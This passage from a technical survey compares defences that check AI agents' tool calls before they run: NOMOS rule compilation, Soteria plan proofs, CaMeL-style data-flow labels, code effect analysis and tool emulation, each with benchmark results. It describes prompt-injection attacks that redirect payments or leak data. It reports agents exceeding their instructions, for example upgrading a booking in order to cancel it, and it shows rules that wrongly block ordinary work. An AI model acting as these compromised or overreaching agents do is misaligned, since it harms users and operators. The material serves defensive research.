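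*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Models also make mistakes when they write rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for a simulated household robot and reported 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. On the usual definitions, this means that nearly all the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous ones. Their paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is hard to reconcile with that recall. One rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

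### NOMOS: from a policy document to rules

The pouring rule did at least work as written. Some generated rules can't work at all, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens. NOMOS is a compiler that takes a written policy, such as an airline's instructions for customer service, and produces rules that a simple program can apply to each tool call. It has four steps:

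1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. For each rule, it picks a condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared and names the tools that the rule should guard. The model does this five times.
3. A program checks every candidate, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
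4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

For example, the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights while the reservation is in basic economy. NOMOS calls this a forbidden rule, because it blocks a call while its condition holds. NOMOS also has preconditions, which block a call until a condition holds, such as the user having confirmed a booking.

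When the agent runs, the gate (the program that applies the rules) takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a prompt injection causes the agent to claim that the user approved a payment, the claim has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so if a booking fails, the agent has to ask the user again before retrying.

### Rules that can't work

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 candidate retail rules.

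| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't accept | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and NOMOS can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

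The first defect came from a sensible instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

As an example of the argument defect, suppose the shop's policy lets staff delete an order only for the customer who placed it. A model might turn this into a precondition that compares the `customer_id` argument of `delete_orders` with the person asking. But `delete_orders` accepts only an environment and an age. With no `customer_id` to read, the condition is never true, so the rule blocks every deletion. A program can find this defect without understanding the policy, by comparing the arguments the condition reads with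 those in the tool's schema. NOMOS then removes the tool from the rule and, if no tools are left, rejects the rule.

The read-only policy from the Aegis paper appears to have the same defect. In JSON Schema, a condition on a missing argument counts as met, so a call with no `query` argument matches the policy as if it contained a forbidden word. If the shop applied this policy to `delete_orders`, the policy would block every call, even on staging.

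The defect can also have the opposite effect and stop a rule from blocking anything. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a forbidden rule's condition counts as false when the argument is missing. One rule was supposed to stop emails to unknown addresses, but it read an argument named `recipient`, and the email tool's argument was named `recipients`. Someone reading the rule file could easily have thought the protection was in place.

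The 79 and 53 candidates include many repeats from the five attempts, and only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which couldn't work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which couldn't. With the checks on, every rule could work, but this result was almost guaranteed because Yu and colleagues counted a rule as unworkable if it had one of the defects that the checks look for. The checks were still needed with a more capable model, because 6 of its 91 candidates also read arguments that the tools didn't accept.

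NOMOS checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. It also can't detect from a rule's structure whether the rule matches the policy's meaning. The basic economy rule blocked some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. In a telecom example, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue.

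Yu and colleagues caught the telecom error by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent working without them. In runs where that agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This test seems useful and easy to run for anyone who already has such recordings, since it neither calls a model nor executes anything.

### What working rules cost

NOMOS cut the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate, hand-written rules. The airline agent made only about a third as many changes as before, because the gate refused many of its attempts, but it completed slightly more tasks. The airline improvement is smaller under a looser reading of the policy, in which a single "yes" from the customer can cover several changes,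 because the original violation rate is then 36.8%.

The results were much less favourable on AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace messaging service. Here the argument check made the difference between two otherwise identical sets of rules:

| Rules in force | Successful attacks (of 105) | Harmless tasks completed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 19 (90.5%) |
| NOMOS before the repair | 15 | 12 (57.1%) |
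| NOMOS after the repair | 0 | 3 (14.3%) |

Before the repair, one rule checked only the `recipient` argument. Several of the tools it guarded had no such argument, so the rule never blocked calls to them. All 15 successful attacks got through because of this gap. The repair gave those tools a broader condition, which blocks a call unless the user has named its target (a person, channel or web address), and this stopped all 15 attacks.

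But acting on something a colleague posted is a normal part of working in Slack. If a user asks for a summary of the article Bob shared, the agent gets the article's address from Bob's message. It would get an attacker's address the same way, and the rule treats both the same. The repaired rule worked as written, but it prevented the agent from doing most of its work.

Few teams would accept an agent that completes 3 tasks out of 21, but the agent might complete more in practice. NOMOS either allows or blocks a call, and each AgentDojo task is a single instruction with no user to answer questions. A real user could reply with the article's address, which would satisfy the rule, though Yu and colleagues didn't test this. Task completion also fell less where users tend to name the target themselves, by 5.0 percentage points for travel and 8.3 for banking, although both samples were small enough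 that these drops could be due to chance.

### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is silent?

With Aegis and AgentSpec, developers or operators write the rules, and a model can help draft them. With Progent, a model writes the rules for each request. An organization, a developer and a user can also add permanent rules in a fixed order of priority, so nobody can permit what someone higher in the order has forbidden. NOMOS starts from the organization's document, but an engineer still has to prepare the list of conditions, and the compiler can't express anything outside that list.

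A policy written from the user's request can only be as specific as the request. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, while NOMOS reduced it to zero. Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two requests to pay a bill, neither of which named the recipient's account. The model therefore had no basis for restricting the recipient, and Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS enforced a standing policy that money could go only to recipients named by the user or found in the account's history.

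This comparison comes from a competitor. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, knowing what the attacks were, and revised the banking policy after seeing it interfere with harmless tasks. The airline and retail results are better evidence because those policies came with their benchmark. The banking policy also left a gap because it permits payments to people already in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent made such a payment on an attacker's instructions.

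No policy covers everything, so each system also needs a default:

| System | A call that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Aegis | Runs, unless it looks high-risk |
| AgentSpec | Runs |
| Progent | Blocked |
| NOMOS | Runs |

In NOMOS, a fact that a rule needs may also be missing. When that happens, a precondition blocks the call, while a "forbidden" rule lets it through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for anything that requires confirmation or authorization.

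A rule may be missing even though the policy covers the case. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tests, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. An employee who read the policy would reasonably assume the software enforced both.

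Suppose the shop adds two tools, `count_orders` and `purge_backups`, and nobody updates the rules. AgentSpec and NOMOS would let the agent purge the backups, and Aegis probably would too. Progent would block the purge but also the harmless count. A reasonable compromise is to allow tools that only read non-sensitive data and block everything else until someone writes a rule for it. Shi and colleagues did something similar in their AgentDojo tests, where a permanent rule allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools and the model's policy for each task governed the rest.

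## Can a whole plan be checked before its first step?

The rules in the last section were used to check one call at a time, even when they took earlier calls into account. Some harm only appears when several calls are read together. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, because the airline lets customers cancel business bookings, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. Someone who saw only the upgrade would have had little reason to object. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the reservations ended up cancelled.

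An agent can likewise leak a secret by reading it in one permitted step and sending it somewhere in a later one, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*.

Missing steps are harder still for a check on single calls. If a policy requires every incident ticket to be closed eventually, an agent breaks it by never making the closing call, so the check has no call to block. Even when a check on single calls does catch a violation, it may catch it late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a security alert at length and then tries to cut a computer off from the network, which requires an approval that its plan never included.

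Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team. Their checker, which reads the whole plan, caught all seven. A simple checker that looked only at where each call's arguments came from caught one. They designed the plans to evade the simple checker, so the result illustrates the difference between the checkers but doesn't show how often it matters. A rule that depends on earlier calls, like the shop's condition about `list_orders`, could have caught four of the other six, but not the two in which a required step never happened.

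To get a whole plan, the harness has to make the model write one before the model sees any results. The plan can include branches, such as "if the list is empty, stop".

### A deletion that needs a backup

Suppose the shop decides that nobody may delete orders without a backup. It gives each tool a *precondition*, which must be true before the call, and a *postcondition*, which should be true after it. Together they form the tool's *contract*.

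| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `list_orders(env, days)` | none | returns a list |
| `make_backup(env)` | none | `backup_exists(env)` |
| `delete_orders(env, days)` | `backup_exists(env)` | those orders are gone |

The agent proposes this plan:

```
1  make_backup("staging")
2  delete_orders("staging", 90)
```

The checker begins with no known facts. Step 1 needs none, and its postcondition adds `backup_exists("staging")`. Step 2 needs exactly that fact, so the plan passes. Now suppose the agent leaves the backup out:

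```
1  list_orders("staging", 90)
2  delete_orders("staging", 90)
```

After step 1, the checker has established only that the agent has a list. It rejects the plan at step 2 and can report which fact is missing, so the agent can add what the plan needs. A plan that backed up production and then deleted from staging would fail at the same step.

Branches are where a checker of this kind does better than a trial run:

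```
1  orders = list_orders("staging", 90)
2  if there are more than 100 orders: make_backup("staging")
3  delete_orders("staging", 90)
```

A trial with 500 orders would succeed, but the checker considers both branches, and after step 2 it keeps only what is true on both. The backup exists on only one branch, so the plan fails the check at step 3.

This whole check runs offline. It uses `backup_exists` only as a label that one tool produces and another requires, so it doesn't depend on what a backup is.

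### How Soteria proves things about a plan

Soteria does this kind of reasoning for plans that a model writes. First, a model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy and the tool definitions. A person then goes through the policy clause by clause, correcting the draft and adding what it missed. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

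For each task, a planning model writes a plan as a set of stages, with the tool to call at each stage and the conditions that lead to each next stage. Soteria turns the plan into logical statements and passes them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove them automatically. If Dafny cannot prove them, the plan may be wrong, or the proof may have been too hard for Dafny to find.

Soteria checks three properties:

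1. **Tool contracts.** The precondition of each call must follow from the postconditions of earlier calls and the conditions on the branch taken. Soteria's preconditions cover only the call's own arguments, such as a payment amount that must be positive.
2. **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. If the shop's plan deleted the orders when there were fewer than 100 and asked the user when there were more, it would have nowhere to go with exactly 100.
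3. **Policy compliance.** Every possible run of the plan must obey the rules that relate one call to another.

In Soteria, the shop's backup requirement would belong under policy compliance, because it concerns an earlier call. To check such rules, Soteria adds an imaginary log to the plan, with an entry for each call that a rule mentions. An entry holds the call's position, arguments and result. The shop's rule becomes a statement about the log:

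```
for every delete_orders call D in the log,
there is a make_backup call B in the log such that
    B comes before D,
    B has the same environment as D, and
    B returned success
```

The proof fails for the plan without a backup because its log contains a deletion but no backups. Dafny checks the statement at each point where the plan can end, so the error message names the broken rule. When a tool contract fails, the error message instead identifies a particular call.

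The planner gets the error message and can try again, up to eight times. Soteria also lets it reuse smaller, already verified plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking. With these smaller plans, 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks passed within the limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes completely, Soteria goes ahead with the best one and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

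The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and it can depart from the plan. Soteria's SpecMonitor component therefore checks each proposed call against the rules again just before the call runs. If SpecMonitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

### How well it worked

He and colleagues tried Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing files. They compared it with no check, a model judge, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task and broke no rule.

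| Model and tasks | Success, no check | Success, best other check | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no check | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
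| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |

Soteria had no violations with any model. Without a check, Opus 4.6 broke 62 rules over the three benchmarks. Soteria cost more on the airline and retail tasks because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per reply, depending on the model.

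The zero violations show that SpecMonitor enforces its rules, but they are little evidence that the rules capture the policy, because the team counted violations with those same rules, and corrected and added to them while auditing the results. For example, in the case of the upgraded reservation, Soteria would require the missing check for flown flights. But its printed cancellation rule accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed in business class, so an agent that upgraded a booking and looked it up again would apparently still be allowed to cancel it.

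Verifying the plan also prevented few violations on its own. The team added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
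| The same, with SpecMonitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

A proof about a plan doesn't constrain an agent that ignores the plan. Checking each call provided most of the safety and much of the improvement in success. Success improved because blocking a violation gives the agent a chance to do the task properly. He and colleagues didn't test SpecMonitor without a plan, so it is hard to say how much the plan contributed. They do report that without a plan, Opus 4.6 often gave up on retail tasks and handed the customer to a human after finding everything it needed.

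Two other results count against Soteria. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria succeeded 50.8% of the time and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% with no check, counting tasks where it broke rules. Whether the lower rate is a loss depends on how much the rules matter. One of them requires the agent to read back every file it writes.

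### Where did that value come from?

A plan can have all the right steps in the right order and still do harm through a value it picks up along the way. Suppose the developer asks the agent to delete old orders from staging, using the age given in a support ticket:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
days   = extract(ticket, "minimum age in days")
delete_orders("staging", days)
```

Anyone who can edit the ticket can change the age to one day, and the plan will stay the same. *Data-flow checking* is meant to catch this. It labels each value by its origin and carries the label over to anything computed from that value. Here, "staging" comes from the user's request, while `days` comes from the ticket. A policy could then require the age passed to `delete_orders` to come from the user. Labels can also record who may read a secret, so that a policy can stop the agent from sending it to anyone else.

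The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two models. The first receives the user's request but never any tool results, and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The second reads untrusted material, such as the ticket, and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, keeps the labels and checks the policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in the ticket can therefore change the value of `days` but can't add a step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that if the program branches on something in the ticket, the hidden instruction can still influence which branch runs.

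Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the usefulness that CaMeL gave up in its original tests on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Later measurements are less kind. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran it on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
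| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. But GPT-5.4-mini resisted most of them without help, so CaMeL reduced attack success by 5 percentage points while reducing useful work by about 25. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments. The models tested were also small, which matters because CaMeL depends on the model's ability to write a correct program without seeing any data.

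CaMeL fixes its plan in advance but checks the labels only as the plan runs. CaMeLoT does part of that check before the plan runs. It gives each variable in the plan one of four levels of trust, and a computed value gets the level of its least trusted input. A model checker, a program that explores every path through a system, then looks for a path that breaks a policy. In the ticket example, it would find that the third step passes an untrusted value to `delete_orders`. The planner receives that path and can revise the plan before any step runs.

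Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The rest depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. They ran both systems on 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 42 cases, both accepted a plan that did what the user wanted. In 22, both accepted a plan that didn't, and in 17, both blocked the plan. They disagreed on the other 16, mostly because CaMeL blocked something based on run-time information. The test included no attacks, so the blocks only prevented useful work.

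The same trade-off appears when every label is checked before the first step. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces secrecy and trust through a complete plan and rejects it if, for example, untrusted data would control an action that requires trusted input. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but turning on the label check reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. If the shop really does keep its deletion age in support tickets, the check rejects the plan the developer wanted. NOMOS had the same problem with links that colleagues posted in Slack.

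SPA also doesn't let the planner revise a rejected plan. Girrens and Wang worry that a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes, while Soteria and CaMeLoT rely on revising rejected plans to get useful ones. The worry seems strongest when the rules have gaps, because if the rules are sound, a plan that passes is acceptable however many attempts it took.

Labels only help while they stay attached to the values. SPA stores them with anything the agent saves, so an account number from a dubious invoice is still marked untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice the next day. Labels are easily lost when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent put a summary of the data into its request to the next agent, which treated the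 whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. They fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with the labels attached. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and never with the fix.

### Reading code that the agent wrote

CaMeL's plans are easy to analyse because its version of Python leaves out the language features that make analysis hard. Many agents instead write ordinary code and submit it through a single tool, such as `run_python`, so the entire program is one argument of one call.

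A checker can parse that argument. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer*, an open-source tool for checking agents' actions, includes an example rule that amounts to this:

```
raise an error if
    the agent called get_url earlier in the run,
    it now calls run_python, and
    the code imports the module "os"
```

The `os` module gives a Python program access to files and other programs. The rule checks both an earlier call and the structure of the new code, and is meant to stop an agent from following malicious instructions on a web page. Invariant Labs also gives a stricter rule for email, which forbids running any code after the agent has read an untrusted message.

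Like patterns for shell commands, the import rule misses other ways of doing the same thing. It would also flag a harmless script that imports `os` to list a folder.

A stricter approach is to have the agent write in a language whose compiler can rule out leaks. Odersky and colleagues use Scala 3, with an experimental feature that tracks which *capabilities* a piece of code uses. A capability is an object that lets code do something, such as write to a particular file. Secret data comes in a wrapper, and code can only work on it with functions that use no capabilities:

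```scala
val orders = readClassified("orders.csv")
orders.map(text => text.toUpperCase)      // accepted
orders.map(text => report.write(text))    // rejected
```

The third line fails to compile because `report` is a capability to write a file, so the code never runs. Any function that could pass the data on has to use some capability, so the compiler doesn't need a list of dangerous functions. The check relies on the compiler and the library that supplies the capabilities being correct. Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write such code without doing significantly worse at their tasks.

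The agent submits one piece of code at a time and can look at ordinary results before writing the next, which makes it more flexible than an agent with a fixed plan. But the compiler checks only what the code can access. If the shop grants a capability to delete orders from staging, the compiler will accept code that deletes them after one day instead of 90.

### When the results come in

A plan written in advance has to allow for results that nobody has seen yet. This is manageable on AgentDojo, where CaMeL's plans average about five tool calls and four branches. It is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because any click may bring up something unexpected. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for this kind of work average 41 tool calls and 40 branches. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with tasks that change as results arrive, reports that a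 GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than with none, though those defences were not limited to ones that plan ahead.

One option is to plan again as new information arrives. In its customer service tests, Soteria wrote and verified a new plan after each customer message. Each proof covers only the steps up to the next message, so it doesn't depend on what the customer will say. Repeated planning and verification take more computation, and a planner that sees new material may also see an attacker's instructions. CaMeL and SPA avoid this exposure by hiding tool results from the planner.

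A more basic limit is that the proof covers only the contracts, which are somebody's description of the tools. The contract for `make_backup` says that a backup exists afterwards. If the tool writes an empty file and reports success, the checker will still accept every proof that uses the contract. A contract can also be accurate but omit something important. At PocketOS, the backups were on the deleted volume, so a plan could have satisfied `backup_exists` and still destroyed both the data and its backups.

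Some systems compare the contracts with what happens during the run. Soteria checks each tool's result against its postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, since its proofs can no longer be trusted. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) works without a complete plan. It keeps a record of established facts, allows a call only if the record satisfies the call's precondition, and adds the result to the record only if the postcondition holds. In the shop, if `make_backup` returned an error, ToolGate would not add `backup_exists` to the record and so would not allow the deletion.

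These checks can only use what the tool returns, so an empty backup reported as a success would pass unless the postcondition also covered the backup's size or contents. They also run after each call, so they can catch a failed backup before `delete_orders` runs but can't prevent `delete_orders` from removing more than its contract says.

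## What can be learned about an action's effects without running it or logging in?

A checker that relies on a tool's contract depends on its author having described the tool correctly. To find out what `delete_orders` would do, a developer can also use the tool's code, a model's guess at the result, a saved copy of the system's state, or a preview from the tool itself. Reading a tool's description requires no access, but the most informative previews log in with a live credential, so they are not offline checks.

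### What a tool's description is worth

A tool's developer writes a description that tells the model what the tool does and what its arguments mean. A check can use this description without running the tool, but the description may be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code on 2,214 MCP servers. On 775 of them (35%), at least one tool's description disagreed with its code. The share of individual tools with this problem may be quite different, because a server is counted even if only one of its descriptions is wrong.

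Some tools have no description. One Python toolkit for building MCP servers can take the description from the comment at the top of a function, so a developer who leaves out the comment publishes a tool without a description. The paper also suggests that tool descriptions on the same server tend to have the same flaws, because their developers share habits and templates. Someone who finds one bad description should probably distrust the others on that server.

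A tool's description can be accurate but incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool named `write_file`, described only as writing text to a file. The code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. That hardly matters for an open-source project, but a company working on secret code might object.

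A description is better evidence of danger than of safety. If the shop's developer wrote that `delete_orders` removes orders permanently, a check can reasonably rely on that and ask the user before the action runs. If the description doesn't mention backups, the action may or may not delete them too.

### Reading the tool's code

Suppose the code behind the shop's tool looks like this:

```python
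def delete_orders(environment, older_than_days):
    db = connect(ADDRESSES[environment], SHOP_TOKEN)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE age_days > ?", [older_than_days])
    metrics.send("delete_orders", environment)
```

The query has no condition that limits it to test orders. The tool uses the same token for staging and production, and it reports each call to a statistics service. None of this is visible in the call. Even the code doesn't show which database address is stored under "staging" today or how many orders match.

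Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that does part of this reading automatically. It looks for a tool's *effects*, meaning its interactions with the outside world, such as writing a file or sending data over a network. People first label the library functions that cause effects. The prototype then follows every possible path through the tool's code, without running it, and records which labelled functions the tool can reach.

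The labels should go on functions with a specific purpose. At the lowest level, a program uses the same operation to write to a file, a network connection or another program, so finding that operation reveals little about the tool's effect. If a tool uses it directly, Adam and colleagues propose that the analyser either reject the tool or assume the broadest possible effect.

The result is a short summary called a *synopsis*. For `write_file`, it amounts to this:

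```
path     -> file write
content  -> file write
content  -> network write
```

The last line exposes the statistics collection. The tool's developer runs the analysis in advance, and the server sends the synopsis to the user's harness when the two connect. Before each call, the harness compares the synopsis with a policy, for example:

```
deny everything, except:
    allow network writes
    if the user asked for file edits, allow file writes in ~/workspace
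if the session contains sensitive data, deny network writes
```

When the session contains secret code, the harness blocks `write_file` because of the network write. It would also block the tool for an open-source project, because the policy permits writes only in one folder and the analysis has to cover every path a caller might pass. The harness could check the path in this call, but the synopsis doesn't guarantee that the tool writes to exactly that path.

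Adam and colleagues add small sandboxes inside the tool to avoid blocking so much. The developer replaces the function for writing files with a wrapped version from a trusted library. The harness sends a policy with each call, and the wrapper blocks any write to a location the policy doesn't permit. This part of the check happens while the tool runs, when the path is known.

A developer might forget a wrapper or fail to pass it the policy, so the analyser makes a second pass over the code. It checks that effects go through wrappers and that nothing in the tool can alter the policy before it reaches them. The harness treats any unwrapped effect as unrestricted and blocks the tool unless the policy explicitly allows that effect.

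### A copied file and a published key

In another example from Adam and colleagues, the leak takes two tool calls. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying the `.env` configuration file from an existing one. Later, the developer asks the agent to publish the project on GitHub. The agent copies the file with one call and runs Git commands with another, and the commands upload everything in the project, including any private API key in the `.env` file.

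Each call does what the developer asked. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 make this mistake. Permanently banning uploads would prevent it, but would also stop the agent from publishing projects whose configuration file contains only a harmless debugging setting.

Their prototype uses a new policy for each call. When the copied file contains a key, the policy for the Git call forbids sending that file out. The prototype can enforce this by cutting off the network during the call, or by hiding `.env` from Git, which still lets Git publish the rest of the project. Without the sandboxes, the analysis can't determine what a shell command will do, so it blocks every shell command once the session contains a key.

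But the prototype doesn't detect that the file contains a key. Adam and colleagues assume an "oracle" that supplies the right policy before each call. In practice, a person or another program would have to notice the key, which may well be the hardest part of preventing this leak.

The prototype was tested by recording agent sessions and replaying them under four kinds of protection. The Git example was one of three scenarios. In another, the agent saved a configuration file in the wrong folder, and in the third, a tool collected statistics while the developer worked on secret code. Each scenario also had a harmless version that the protection should allow.

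| Protection | Harmless versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox and the code analysis both wrongly blocked a harmless request that involved changing `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. The fixed sandbox blocked it because changes to that file are usually suspicious. The analysis alone couldn't determine which files the tool would write to, so it blocked all writes.

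In this test, reading the code was enough to stop every harmful call, and the sandboxes only recovered useful work. The test shows that the parts can work together on a real MCP server, but it can't establish an error rate because it used only three scenarios, all chosen by the designers, with correct policies supplied.

The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make analysis easier. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, and Adam and colleagues expect more false positives there. The analysis also stops wherever a tool calls a shell, a database or a web service. The harm from `delete_orders` would happen in such a system, so the synopsis would show that the tool writes to the network but not whether it deletes one order or all of them.

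A company that runs a tool on its own servers may not publish the code. If it supplies a synopsis, the user needs some assurance that the servers run the code the analyser examined. Adam and colleagues suggest remote attestation, which uses special hardware to verify which program a machine is running, but they don't list it among the parts they built.

### Asking a model to imagine the result

When the code isn't available, a language model can simulate the tool. This approach goes back to ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), which Lin and Milani Fard (2025) describe in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*. A model reads the tool's description and the agent's call, then writes output that the tool might return. The agent continues as if the output were real, so the whole task runs without touching a real system. Another model then reads the full sequence and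 rates the likelihood and severity of the risks. Lin and Milani Fard report that the agents in ToolEmu's experiments failed more than 20% of the time.

An emulator can only invent the facts it lacks. Lin and Milani Fard describe a user who wants to stop the five programs using the most processing power. The agent requests a list of running programs, ToolEmu makes one up, and the agent then tries to stop programs that don't exist. A judge reading this sequence can't tell whether stopping the user's real programs would be harmful.

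An emulated `delete_orders` might report that it removed 212 orders, but that number has no connection to the shop's database. A model can predict what usually happens when somebody deletes old records from staging, but the worst accidents tend to come from unusual details of a particular system, such as a token that also works on production or backups stored on the same volume. Emulation therefore seems more useful for finding ways an agent could go wrong before it is deployed than for approving a specific call.

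Lin and Milani Fard try to reduce the guesswork by running the agent's opening actions for real, as long as they only read information. Their evaluator emulates the first action that would change something and every action after it, giving the emulator the real results so far. In the shop example, it would run `list_orders` to get the actual number of old orders, then emulate only the deletion.

This requires a lot of access. For instance, a call to `list_orders` uses the shop's live token. Lin and Milani Fard assume that the agent and the evaluator both have full administrative rights on the user's computer, which they acknowledge is dangerous. Reading can also expose passwords and keys. A model decides which actions only read, so if it mistook a change for a read, the evaluator would execute the change instead of emulating it.

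The judging part was tested on 162 cases from R-Judge, a benchmark of agent behaviour that labels each case as risky or safe. The judge did much better when it also received a *risk description*, a text about what the request left unclear and what could go wrong.

| Source of the risk description | Model acting as judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 54.9% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.1% |
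| Written by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 73.5% |
| Supplied with R-Judge | GPT-3.5 | 75.3% |
| Supplied with R-Judge | GPT-4 | 78.4% |

Without a description, GPT-3.5 did little better than chance. People wrote the descriptions in R-Judge, and ones written by GPT-4 were nearly as helpful. Both models are now very old, so a current judge would probably score higher.

The table does not show whether the evaluator's main idea, reading real information first, helps, because the version in this experiment could not yet take in that information. According to the paper's abstract, experiments showed a benefit from it, but the paper reports only comparisons of risk descriptions and models. Lin and Milani Fard list a test of the real information as future work.

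### Looking things up in a saved snapshot

A check can replace some guesswork with recorded facts. Every night, the shop could run a program that saves to a file the database address behind each environment name and the number of orders of each age. A check could then look up "staging" in that file without a network connection or a credential. The nightly program would still need a token to log in, but it can run where the agent has no access to that token.

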